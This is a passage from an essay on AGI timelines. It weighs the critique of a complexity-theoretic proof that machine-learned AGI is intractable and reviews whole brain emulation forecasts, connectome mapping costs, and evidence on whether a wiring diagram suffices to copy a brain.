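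Much of the paper is directed at people who call AGI inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that these people would need to prove that a fast procedure exists and that they have it. That is a fair standard for a claim of inevitability. Few forecasts meet it, but someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2040 isn't claiming that it is inevitable.

### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out that the proof doesn't stick to the task Ingenia is given. In that task, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which needn't have anything to do with people. A method could learn from human data and fail on these other examples. The proof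 therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, which computer scientists have roughly known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy argues that the proof must be flawed by replacing human behaviour with photographs. If each picture is treated as a situation and its correct label as a behaviour, the same proof would show that learning to label the pictures in ImageNet, the collection AlexNet was trained on, is intractable. But AlexNet learned to label them in 2012. One could reply that ImageNet is a fixed collection, while the theorem concerns what happens as $n$ grows. Guerzhoy has a simpler example that avoids this reply. Learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey is easy at any size, yet the proof would apply to it just as well.

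Van Rooij has stressed that the proof uses only distributions from which a fast program can draw examples, not completely arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy answers that these still include a great deal that no person would do. A fast program can generate illegal chess moves, or the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it. Human behaviour has much more structure, so a model of how people play chess can start by ruling out every illegal move.

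He sees several obstacles to repairing the proof. One is that a reduction can't produce examples of human behaviour without a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and psychology is nowhere near having one.

Another possible repair is to find some part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, including algorithms for encryption. If someone encodes a message with a secret list of random numbers and the training data leave out the list, no learner can predict the result. But failing at this wouldn't count against an AI, and the person's friends couldn't do it either. If the data include the intermediate steps, or a computer program for the same algorithm, the task may become easy. For this repair to work, the behaviour would have to be both hard to learn and worth learning.

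A proof would probably also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. AlexNet was built to detect the same features everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs but would be useless for random noise. No method is best on every possible problem, but one may suit human behaviour unusually well. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that anyone has found such a method or that learning AGI is feasible, only that the paper hasn't shown it to be infeasible.

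### Hard problems with easy cases

This dispute is about the difference between worst-case hardness and the difficulty of one particular problem. Suppose you are choosing guests for a party, and every condition involves two people. You must invite Ann or Bob, you can't invite both Bob and Carol, and you must invite Carol or Dan. If you leave out Ann, you have to invite Bob, which rules out Carol, so you have to invite Dan. Each choice forces the next, and if you reach a contradiction you go back and invite Ann, so a computer can do this even for a million guests.

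If the conditions involve three people, leaving out Ann may still leave you to choose between Bob and Carol. These choices multiply, and the problem becomes NP-hard. Many such guest lists are still easy, though. If inviting Ann satisfies every condition, you can invite her and stop. Guerzhoy uses the general form of this puzzle, called satisfiability, to argue that showing a class of problems has some hard members doesn't show that a particular member is hard.

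A newspaper sudoku is also easy because its size is fixed. Worst-case hardness describes how the resources needed to solve a puzzle grow as puzzles get larger. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025) makes the same point about physics, that a single case can't be computationally hard in this sense because solving it takes a fixed amount of resources. That amount could still be enormous.

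Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a program generating human behaviour exists and may run quickly, which creates a further problem for their theorem. A "learning method" that ignored its data and simply printed this program would solve Ingenia's task at once, provided $K$ left room for it. Nobody has such a method, but in complexity theory a problem is intractable only if no fast method exists, known or unknown. Human behaviour alone therefore can't be intractable in the theorem's sense if a fast program generates it. Only a varied family of possible behaviours can be, and someone would have to specify that family and show that people's behaviour could have been any member of it. Engineers still have to find the program, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long that will take.

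Children's ability to learn human behaviour does not show that it is easy to learn, because children start with brains that evolution shaped for the purpose. Protein folding is a similar case. It is NP-hard in standard models, yet the proteins in our bodies fold without trouble. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* argues that this shows only that the proteins evolution kept are ones that fold. Likewise, the fact that children learn human behaviour shows that one kind of learner can do so, but not how hard it would be to build another.

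### The argument since 2024

Van Rooij sometimes words the result more carefully. According to a summary on the Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024), she told an audience that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Guerzhoy could accept most of that statement. Engineers make additional assumptions whenever they choose an architecture, and the theorem doesn't settle whether good enough assumptions exist.

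In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in a psychology journal in June 2026, van Rooij and Guest drop the more careful wording. They treat the theorem as established and don't discuss Guerzhoy's objection. They write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" through machine learning. The Sun has about five billion years left, enough time for the computer in the earlier example to run the $2^n$ program up to an $n$ of about 117, but the theorem doesn't connect human cognition to that program or to that value of $n$.

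They also accept in a footnote that AI may imitate or predict people on "well-circumscribed tasks", though not across all domains. This could be a reply to the ImageNet example, since labelling photographs is a narrow task. But it doesn't fix the proof, because the formal version of AI-by-Learning has no condition about breadth, and a situation in it is any string of bits, whatever it describes.

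*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) examines a wider set of arguments about the limits of language models and finds that even those that can be stated formally are far from proven, usually because cognitive science isn't developed enough or because a worst-case result doesn't cover the average case. It still recommends stating such arguments formally, because this exposes their assumptions. For example, Guerzhoy could find the flaw in the Ingenia theorem because van Rooij and colleagues had stated their claim precisely, which most people with long timelines haven't done.

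### Testing the claim on working systems

No AI system can refute the theorem, because it is a conditional statement about all distributions of a certain kind. An AI that learned to do everything people do would show only that human behaviour wasn't one of the hard distributions.

The claim that present systems fail Ingenia's standard can be tested empirically, and it looks false for written language. Here the situation is the text so far, and the behaviour is the next word. If 100 words out of 50,000 would be natural continuations, a random guess is right 0.2% of the time. Language models do vastly better than that, since they can write pages of fluent prose. A passage of a thousand words takes roughly 15,000 bits to write down, but a training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP is only about $2^{89}$ operations, so learning human text takes nowhere near $2^n$ operations.

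Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that text leaves out most of a human situation, such as the speaker's face and what happened yesterday, and that the models still make strange mistakes. They write that AI will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", but a system can be wrong in that many situations and still be right nearly all the time. With 100-bit situations, a system that errs in one case out of a thousand errs in about $10^{27}$ of them. People make mistakes at some rate too. Ingenia's task also requires acting like a person, while AGI only has to do what people can do, such as prove a theorem, even if it uses a method no mathematician would choose.

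The 2024 paper predicts that careful tests will find differences between AI and people, which is probably right and will be for some time. But it also says that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. If an AI's failures support the theory but its successes only mean that the test was too weak, then tests can't count against the theory. A better test would measure how the computation needed for training grows as situations become more complex, since the theory predicts that it will eventually grow faster than any polynomial.

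Even that test could not settle the matter, because "eventually" may be a long way off. A method that needs $1.01^n$ steps is intractable, but it takes fewer steps than one that needs $n^3$ for every $n$ from 2 to about 2,300. Engineers could improve such a method for years before its running time became a problem, and they might have AGI by then.

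## Brain emulation forecasts from the 2008 roadmap to 2026

Whole brain emulation would copy an existing human mind rather than find a human-like one by training or simulated evolution, so neither the intractability theorem nor the evolution anchor applies to it. Anyone who thinks human-level AI is millennia away therefore also has to explain why nobody will emulate a brain in the meantime. The main published forecasts put emulation in this century, and they are easier to check than most long forecasts because many of the steps have a measurable cost and scale.

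### From tissue to a running model

Suppose researchers want to emulate a fruit fly. While it is alive, they record its brain activity, for example by giving the neurons a protein that glows when they are active and filming them through a microscope. Then they kill the fly, preserve its brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or joins two into one, so people have to find and correct these mistakes, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that connect them.

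Modellers also need to know what each neuron does with its inputs. A simple model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, uses one equation:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $V$ is the neuron's voltage, $V_{\text{rest}}$ its resting value, $I(t)$ the current arriving through its synapses, $R$ its electrical resistance, and $\tau$ how slowly the charge leaks away. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, passes current to the neurons it connects to, and resets. The modellers need these values for every neuron and a strength for every synapse, and recordings from the living animal are the best way to set them. Finally, they connect the network to a simulated body in a simulated environment, so that firing in the motor neurons moves a leg and the movement changes what the fly senses.

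The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for models that work by the same internal causes as the original. A language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate their style very well. But if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of that person would either have the memory or not.

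### The 2008 roadmap

After a two-day workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap that people in the field still measure progress against. It lists eleven levels of detail for an emulation, from level 1, which treats the brain as a set of functional modules, to level 11, which tracks quantum interactions between molecules. More detailed models need more computing power but less understanding of what each part does. Most of the workshop's experts guessed that a level between 4 and 6 would be enough, though two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9.

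The years below are the earliest in which $1 million would buy enough computing power to run a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP per second | Slower trend | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of neurons, state of synapses | $10^{18}$ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, voltages and currents | $10^{22}$ | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also metabolites and neurotransmitters | $10^{25}$ | 2087 | 2044 |
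| 8 | Also proteins and their states | $10^{27}$ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | $10^{43}$ | 2201 | 2111 |

A level 5 model divides the brain's neurons into about $10^{15}$ small compartments. If updating a compartment takes 1,000 FLOP and each is updated 10,000 times a second, the model needs $10^{22}$ FLOP a second. The computing power a dollar buys rises tenfold every 6.4 years on the trend for ordinary computers, and every 3.7 years on the trend for supercomputers. A \$1 billion project could buy a thousand times as much computing power as a \$1 million project, so it could start 19 years earlier on the slower trend or 11 years earlier on the faster one. For level 5, that means starting in 2049 or 2022. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades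 before that.

The faster trend, which implied that \$1 million would buy $10^{18}$ FLOP a second by 2019, has failed. Frontier became the first supercomputer in the official rankings to reach that speed in 2022, and it cost about \$600 million. That is very close to the slower trend, which implied that \$1 billion would buy that speed by 2023. The later dates in the table are therefore the ones to use, although Sandberg and Bostrom noted that emulation could arrive sooner if it ran well on cheap graphics chips.

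All these dates are for hardware alone. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that other necessary work, such as handling large amounts of tissue and measuring function from images, was harder to forecast because few researchers did it and it had no large market. They also assumed that details below some level do not affect behaviour, and said emulation would be infeasible if this was false. Simulating a body and its surroundings would take comparatively little computing power, at a few hundred trillion FLOP a second.

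The 2008 roadmap estimated that computers of the time could already emulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies. Nobody had produced a complete emulation of any of these by 2025, so something other than computer hardware must have been holding the work back.

### Sandberg's median of 2064

Six years later, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to include the other steps. His program generated 100,000 possible futures by drawing each uncertain quantity at random:

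- The level of detail centres on detailed electrophysiology, roughly level 5, and varies by about one level.
- The computing budget lies between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
- Computing power per dollar follows a curve fitted to past data that eventually flattens out.
- Serious work on scanning begins at some point in the next thirty years and takes about ten more, with a standard deviation of ten.
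- The neuroscience needed to interpret the scans begins at the same time, with a standard deviation of thirty years because Sandberg saw no good way to predict it.

Emulation arrives when the last of the three necessary capabilities does:

$$T_{\text{emulation}} = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\; T_{\text{scanning}},\; T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

If a run has scanning ready in 2041, hardware in 2049 and neuroscience in 2058, its date is 2058. Among the successful runs, the median date was 2064, half fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040.

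The 2064 median counts only the runs that succeeded. In 20% of the runs, computers never became good enough, and including those failures lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 to 40%. With an older set of data on computing costs, the median among successful runs was 2059, but 51% of the runs failed, so the same model could be used to support either "2059" or "probably never". Sandberg asks readers not to treat the failure rates as serious estimates and describes the whole result as largely a combination of his own guesses.

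Robin Hanson objected to the flattening curve in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*. He could believe that computing costs would fall more slowly in future, but not that they would soon stop falling forever while still far above the costs of a biological brain. He also complained that the budget never grew with the economy. A later version of Sandberg's paper drops the cost floor in one calculation, which surprisingly moves the median half a century later, to 2115. Both curves are reasonable, but the exponential one is fitted to the whole history of computing, so it gives more weight to the slow early decades and rises more slowly over the next few.

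Hardware was the last capability to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's main runs and neuroscience in 35%. He pointed out that if hardware comes last, people will see working emulations of small animals years before a human one. If neuroscience comes last, the field may seem stuck for decades and then advance suddenly, with more than enough computing power already available.

### Markram's ten years

In July 2009, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who led the Blue Brain Project, told a TED conference in Oxford that building a human brain was not impossible and could happen within ten years. The European Union later backed the Human Brain Project, which Markram helped found and lead. It ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million.

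Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising the project's narrow aims and its management, and Markram lost his leading role the following year. In 2015 his Blue Brain team published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, but a human brain has nearly three million times as many. The Human Brain Project produced brain atlases, computers with brain-inspired chips and a shared research platform called EBRAINS. It did not produce a simulated human brain, so Markram's forecast, which gave a clear date, was wrong.

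In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as in a human brain, according to Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*. The simulation ran on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs) at 1/120 of normal speed. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses it should have. Judged by neuron count alone, the simulation came five years after Markram's deadline, but it wasn't a copy of anyone's brain because its connections were guessed.

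### Maps of worms and flies

The first connectome, published in 1986, was of *C. elegans*, a worm a millimetre long with about 300 neurons. The work took 15 years. The team's computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory, which was too little for the job, so they traced the neurons by hand on printed images with coloured pens. The result combined sections from several worms. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost \$16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about \$5 million in all.

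Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms, the whole brain of a female fruit fly and the entire central nervous system of a male. Much of the improvement comes from better software. In 2018, reconstructing a fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work. A few years later, the FlyWire project had cut proofreading to 19 minutes per neuron and finished a brain of about 140,000 neurons with 33 person-years of work. For larval zebrafish, the cost is now roughly $100 per neuron.

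The mapping of mammal brains is much further behind. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has mapped densely is one cubic millimetre, containing about 120,000 neurons, and people have proofread only a small fraction of them. The largest piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, with 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons fully proofread.

### Data, not hardware

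A map and a fast computer haven't been enough to emulate the worm's brain. Researchers mapped its connectome forty years ago, and an ordinary home computer can easily run 300 model neurons. But the best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons, because it twists its body into loops that tracking software can't follow, and nobody has measured the electrical properties of many of its neurons. One of the best models, BAAIWorm, includes 136 neurons and reproduces a zigzag crawl towards food.

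Zanichelli and colleagues call today's models "severely data-constrained". In one of their examples, a team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what a worm's neurons would do next. The predictions were good for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Doubling the training data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend held, accurate predictions for 180 steps, or roughly two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

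The shortage is worse for larger brains. In the 1980s, electrodes could record perhaps five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. Microscopes can now record a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second, so capacity has grown 20,000-fold in roughly forty years. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would require 700 times today's capacity for a mouse and 860,000 times for a person. At the historical growth rate, that would take about 26 more years for the mouse and 55 for the human, until the early 2050s and early 2080s.

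Even those dates may be too hopeful. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recording of mammals extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, since light doesn't travel far through brain tissue and electrodes damage it. Researchers don't face these limits with dead tissue, because they can take as long as they like to image it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore hope to learn from flies and fish how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, then apply this to mammals. Forecasts of human emulation before the 2080s mostly depend on that inference working.

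### The price of a mouse connectome

Schons summarises a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, for mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost \$200–300 million. Proofreading would cost \$7–21 billion, and the project could take up to 17 years. Schons says these figures made emulation seem absurd to him at the time. By 2026 he thought a full map was possible in about five years for \$100 million.

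Proofreading accounts for nearly all of the difference. A mouse neuron is far larger than a fly's and has many more branches, so checking one takes 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, reduces this work about 80-fold, according to Schons. Trained on thousands of corrected neurons, it rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape. The non-profit E11 Bio is trying another method, labelling each neuron with its own combination of proteins so that software can tell neighbouring neurons apart by colour.

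Dividing Wellcome's proofreading cost by 80 leaves \$90–260 million. Adding the original imaging cost brings the total to about \$300–560 million, so Schons's \$100 million requires much cheaper imaging too. He expects expansion microscopy to provide that saving by swelling the tissue with a polymer until its synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. In the same essay, he also puts the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", which is closer to the calculated total.

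The starting cost is also uncertain. Schons puts the current cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about \$1,000, or \$70 billion for 70 million neurons. Wellcome's range works out at only \$100–300 per neuron, so it presumably already includes some software improvement. Starting from \$1,000 per neuron, an 80-fold saving would still leave a total cost of nearly \$900 million. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe recent progress more cautiously, as an improvement of "an order of magnitude or more" in key error rates. They claim only that it makes cubic-millimetre volumes affordable, and a mouse brain is more than 400 times larger than that.

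### From fly to mouse to human

The neuron counts and volumes in the table below come from the website summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The mouse row for proofreading assumes 40 hours per neuron and 2,000 working hours a year. The human row assumes that a human neuron takes no longer to proofread than a mouse neuron, which is probably optimistic.

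| | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Proofreading (person-years) | With 80 times less proofreading | Price per neuron for a \$1 billion map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 | 33 | 0.4 | already far cheaper |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 440 | 1.4 million | 17,500 | \$14 |
| Human | 86 billion | about 1.25 million | 1.7 billion | 21 million | about 1 cent |

A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain, and each neuron takes about 85 times as long to proofread, so the whole brain needs over 40,000 times as much proofreading. At the 2025 level of automation, a large and well-funded project could proofread a mouse brain. A human brain would still take 21 million person-years, so software would have to do practically all of the proofreading.

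Imaging time grows with volume, and a human brain is nearly 3,000 times as big as a mouse's. Wellcome's plan for imaging a mouse brain needed 100 microscope-years. The same method would need about 280,000 microscope-years for a human brain, or 28,000 microscopes running for a decade. Storing the raw images at a resolution of 10 nanometres, with two bytes for each point, would take about 80 terabytes for a fly brain, one million terabytes for a mouse brain and over two billion terabytes for a human brain.

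Running the finished model is comparatively easy. Schons estimates that a simple model of a mouse brain would need about 20 GPUs, and a human one 20,000. The GPUs would spend most of their time moving data instead of calculating, so the human model would probably run slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues put the human requirement at around $10^{19}$ FLOP a second. That is only ten times the 2008 figure for level 4, so Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate has held up well. It is less certain that level 4 is detailed enough.

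### The dates researchers now give

Schons led the 2025 report, and the dates in his essay draw on dozens of conversations with experts and on technological trends.

| Brain | Accurate emulation | Likely cost | If progress is slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish or fruit fly | 3 to 8 years, so about 2029–2034 | about \$100 million | no figure given |
| Mouse | 2030s | about \$1 billion | up to 10 years later |
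| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 years later |

He calls these dates optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse and human dates also assume that the emulation of a small brain succeeds first. Zebrafish are probably the closest to that. A collaboration between Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva and then scanned the same animal's brain. Schons reported in early 2026 that the team expected to finish its connectome that year. The fly's connectome is already complete, but the best whole-brain model of the fly reproduces only feeding and grooming, and most of the simulated brain is inactive.

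The human date also depends on large price cuts in the next two decades, because Schons calculates that at current prices the first human connectome would cost about \$100 billion, more than he allows for the entire emulation. Prices have historically fallen too slowly for this. The cost per neuron fell from \$16,500 to \$100 in about 39 years, or tenfold every 17 or 18 years. At that rate, the cost of a mammalian neuron would fall from \$1,000 to \$14 in the late 2050s and to one cent after 2110. His dates are believable only if automated proofreading is a lasting break with the trend, as PATHFINDER suggests it might be.

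Schons is also forecasting an easier achievement than Sandberg and Bostrom were. He expects the first human emulation to be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. A generic emulation that could learn a job would still be AGI.

The forecast date for human brain emulation has moved surprisingly little. The 2008 forecast was "before mid-century", with simple mammals in the 2030s or so, and the 2026 forecast is the late 2040s, with the mouse again in the 2030s. The expected wait has therefore shrunk from about four decades to two. That is mildly encouraging, although the two forecasts rest on different assumptions. The 2008 forecast assumed that computing power would be the main obstacle, while the 2026 forecast assumes cheap brain maps and a way to infer function from them. Sandberg's date of 2064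 falls between Schons's optimistic date and his dates for slower progress, and it can't be scored yet.

### Would AGI come first?

Many people now expect AGI from learned systems well before the late 2040s. Google DeepMind's researchers find powerful AI plausible by 2030, and even the 2023 AI Impacts survey's median date for HLMI, 2047, is about as early as Schons's optimistic date for emulation. Learned systems also have far more money and people behind them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a LessWrong post, asks whether emulation could arrive in time to make the development of superintelligence safer and concludes that it probably wouldn't help. One commenter agreed and called it a bad investment of time or money. Hanson, who thought emulation slightly more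 likely than language models to reach human level first, is now in a small minority.

The usual reply is that AI will speed up neuroscience too. It already has, since PATHFINDER is a learned system. But Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole process, which has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many of them involve handling tissue at a speed set by chemistry. If AI can speed up a share $a$ of the work by a factor $k$, a project that would have taken $T$ years takes

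$$T\left(1 - a + \frac{a}{k}\right)$$

If the project would otherwise run 22 years, from 2026 to 2048, and AI did half the work ten times faster, it would take about 12 years and finish in 2038. Making that half instantaneous would save only about one more year.

Schons may underestimate how much of the slow half could happen in parallel. Chemistry limits how fast one sample can go through the process, but 100 microscopes can do in one year what 20 do in five. Advanced AI could help design and run a laboratory that size, and a richer economy could pay for it. Learning which biological details matter is harder to do in parallel, because each round of experiments depends on the results of the last.

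None of this makes emulation likely to come first. An AI able to run most of a neuroscience programme by itself would already be close to AGI, so the more such an AI speeds up emulation, the more likely it is that AGI came first. Emulation would matter most to AGI timelines if learned systems stalled, because researchers could still pursue it. Even the late end of Schons's range, around 2100, is far earlier than the millennia in Aaronson's guess. Anyone defending a forecast that long would have to argue that emulation can't work at all, perhaps because a preserved brain doesn't contain enough information to show how it behaved when alive.

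## Whether a wiring diagram is enough to copy a brain

Mark Changizi, a cognitive scientist, argued in a 2011 article for Discover that copying a brain might take far more detail than a map of its neurons. The blog post *Mark Changizi on why we're not going to build an artificial human brain...* (2017) reprints the main passage. Engineers design computers so that each level of description can be treated separately. Someone who knows a pocket calculator's logic gates can build a working copy with different transistors, because the designers made sure that only the gates' outputs matter. An evolved brain need not have this separation. If a quirk of chemistry inside a neuron helped an animal survive, natural selection would have kept it, and a copy without the quirk would behave differently. Changizi thought that anyone building an artificial brain might have to go below the level of the neuron,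 "Perhaps all the way down".

### Thompson's evolved circuit

Changizi's evidence came from electronic circuits that scientists had evolved instead of designing. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson 1997) describes the best-known one. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a chip of small cells whose functions and connections software can change. He wanted a circuit that would receive tones of 1 and 10 kilohertz and put out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the waves, but he didn't provide one. The circuit had only 100 cells, each of which reacts within 5 billionths of a second, and one wave of the lower tone lasts 200,000 times as long.

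A computer started with 50 random settings of the cells, each a string of 1,800 bits. It loaded each setting onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the setting by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. It kept the best setting and bred 49 others from the more successful ones by mixing pairs and changing two or three bits at random. None of the first 50 could do the task. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did it with no visible error.

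Thompson then looked for cells the circuit didn't need by fixing their outputs at a constant value and checking whether performance suffered. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Several of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit work less well, and in one case very badly. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Anyone who rebuilt the circuit from its diagram would leave these cells out as useless.

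In 1997, Thompson reported a test of the circuit on a different part of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score there. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Popular accounts often say that the circuit failed on other chips. Thompson worried that it would, but this test didn't use another chip.

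How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* describes a stranger case, also from Sussex. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The resulting circuit produced the wave but contained no oscillator. It used the tracks of its circuit board as an antenna to pick up signals from nearby computers and amplified them, so even a perfect copy would have failed in a room without computers.

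These experiments show that an evolved system can depend on details missing from its diagram. They are weaker evidence about brains, because Thompson tested every candidate on the same chip. Each animal grows its brain from slightly different cells, and the brain has to work when the animal is hot, cold or ill. A design that needed one exact arrangement of molecules would die out. Thompson hoped to make circuits similarly robust by testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures.

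This reply applies better to the general design of a brain than to any particular brain. Each brain adjusts itself over a lifetime, and one person's memories could depend on details that differ from another's. But Thompson's circuit worked again after a little more evolution in its new location, which suggests that a rough copy may be good enough if somebody can tune it to match the original's behaviour.

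### Horgan's code and Koch's worm

The science journalist John Horgan raised a different objection in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, a reply to *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (Sejnowski, 2010), whose subtitle begins "Sooner than you think". He argued that neuroscientists didn't know how the brain encodes information, so they couldn't know what to include in a simulation. Enthusiasts estimated that the brain performs about a quadrillion operations a second by counting one for every signal crossing a synapse. But the brain may also process information at levels above and below the synapse, and it may use many codes that change with experience. The large simulations of the time had no senses or muscles, and their activity resembled sleep or an epileptic seizure.

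Copying doesn't always require knowing the code. A photocopier can reproduce a page of Hungarian for somebody who can't read it. It fails only if the page carries meaning in something the machine doesn't reproduce, such as ink colour in a black-and-white copy. Horgan's objection, like Changizi's, therefore depends on which physical details carry the information.

Koch and Tononi (2008), neuroscientists who worked with detailed simulations of the cortex, called the roundworm a "sobering lesson" in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*. A 1986 map of the worm's nervous system showed about 6,000 chemical synapses, but more than two decades later nobody had a working model of how that system functions. Koch and Tononi added that the strengths of synapses change constantly, so even a complete human map might not be very useful. They didn't expect anyone to simulate a human brain in the foreseeable future.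 Michael Shermer later used Koch's point about the roundworm in *Scientific American* as part of his case for a timeline of centuries.

The worm project lacked data as well as theory. The 1986 map had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, and according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, earlier attempts to complete it assumed without justification that a few neurons were typical of the rest. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* attributes the slow progress of OpenWorm, the best-known simulation project, to a lack of data. One could conclude from these forty years either that wiring isn't enough or that nobody had collected the other measurements.

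### Signals in the worm

In 2023 a team at Princeton measured how signals travel between neurons in a worm's head (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*). They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. They then switched on one neuron at a time, every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, and recorded the responses of other neurons in the head. With 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

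They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram, using the number of synapses as the strength of each connection and gene activity to guess whether it excites or inhibits. The wiring helped somewhat, since directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other, and pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But the simulation predicted the strength of each neuron's response very poorly, scoring below 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than using the average response for every pair.

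The mismatch could be partly due to wrong synapse strengths, so Randi and colleagues used a computer to find the strength and sign for each connection in the diagram that best fit the measured responses. The agreement improved but was still poor. They also tested mutant worms that can hardly release neuropeptides, signalling molecules that drift between cells without a synapse. The wiring diagram predicted these worms' responses somewhat better. In 53 pairs, the second neuron responded in normal worms but not in the mutants, which suggests that the signal travelled entirely outside the synapses. Some of these signals took less than a second, so they aren't just slow changes in the worm's overall state.

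This is the best experimental support for the skeptics, but it has limits. The worms were held still, and the engineered strain crawls at no more than a fifth of the normal speed. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing that could be wrong. Capturing the missing signals doesn't seem to require anything like a copy of every molecule. Most of the 53 pairs have genes for a matching peptide and receptor, so a map that recorded which cells make which molecules might reveal those connections. The team also suggests that signaling by drifting peptides may work unusually well in a tiny worm and may be slower or more local in a mammal.

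Modellers can now check their models against these measurements. The simulation in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* leaves out signals that bypass synapses, and its groups of cooperating neurons differ from those in the measured map. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a smaller core of neurons that control crawling and compares their responses with the same data.

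### The fly's brain from its wiring

The fly results are much more encouraging. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated about 127,000 neurons. Every neuron had the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation and the same electrical constants, which came from earlier work. The fly's connectome supplied the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and software predicted whether each neuron excites or inhibits the others it connects to. The only number left to adjust was the effect of a single synapse.

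The team concentrated on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 helps extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation. After the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. So the particular wiring matters, and the team didn't have to specify the brain's code for sweetness.

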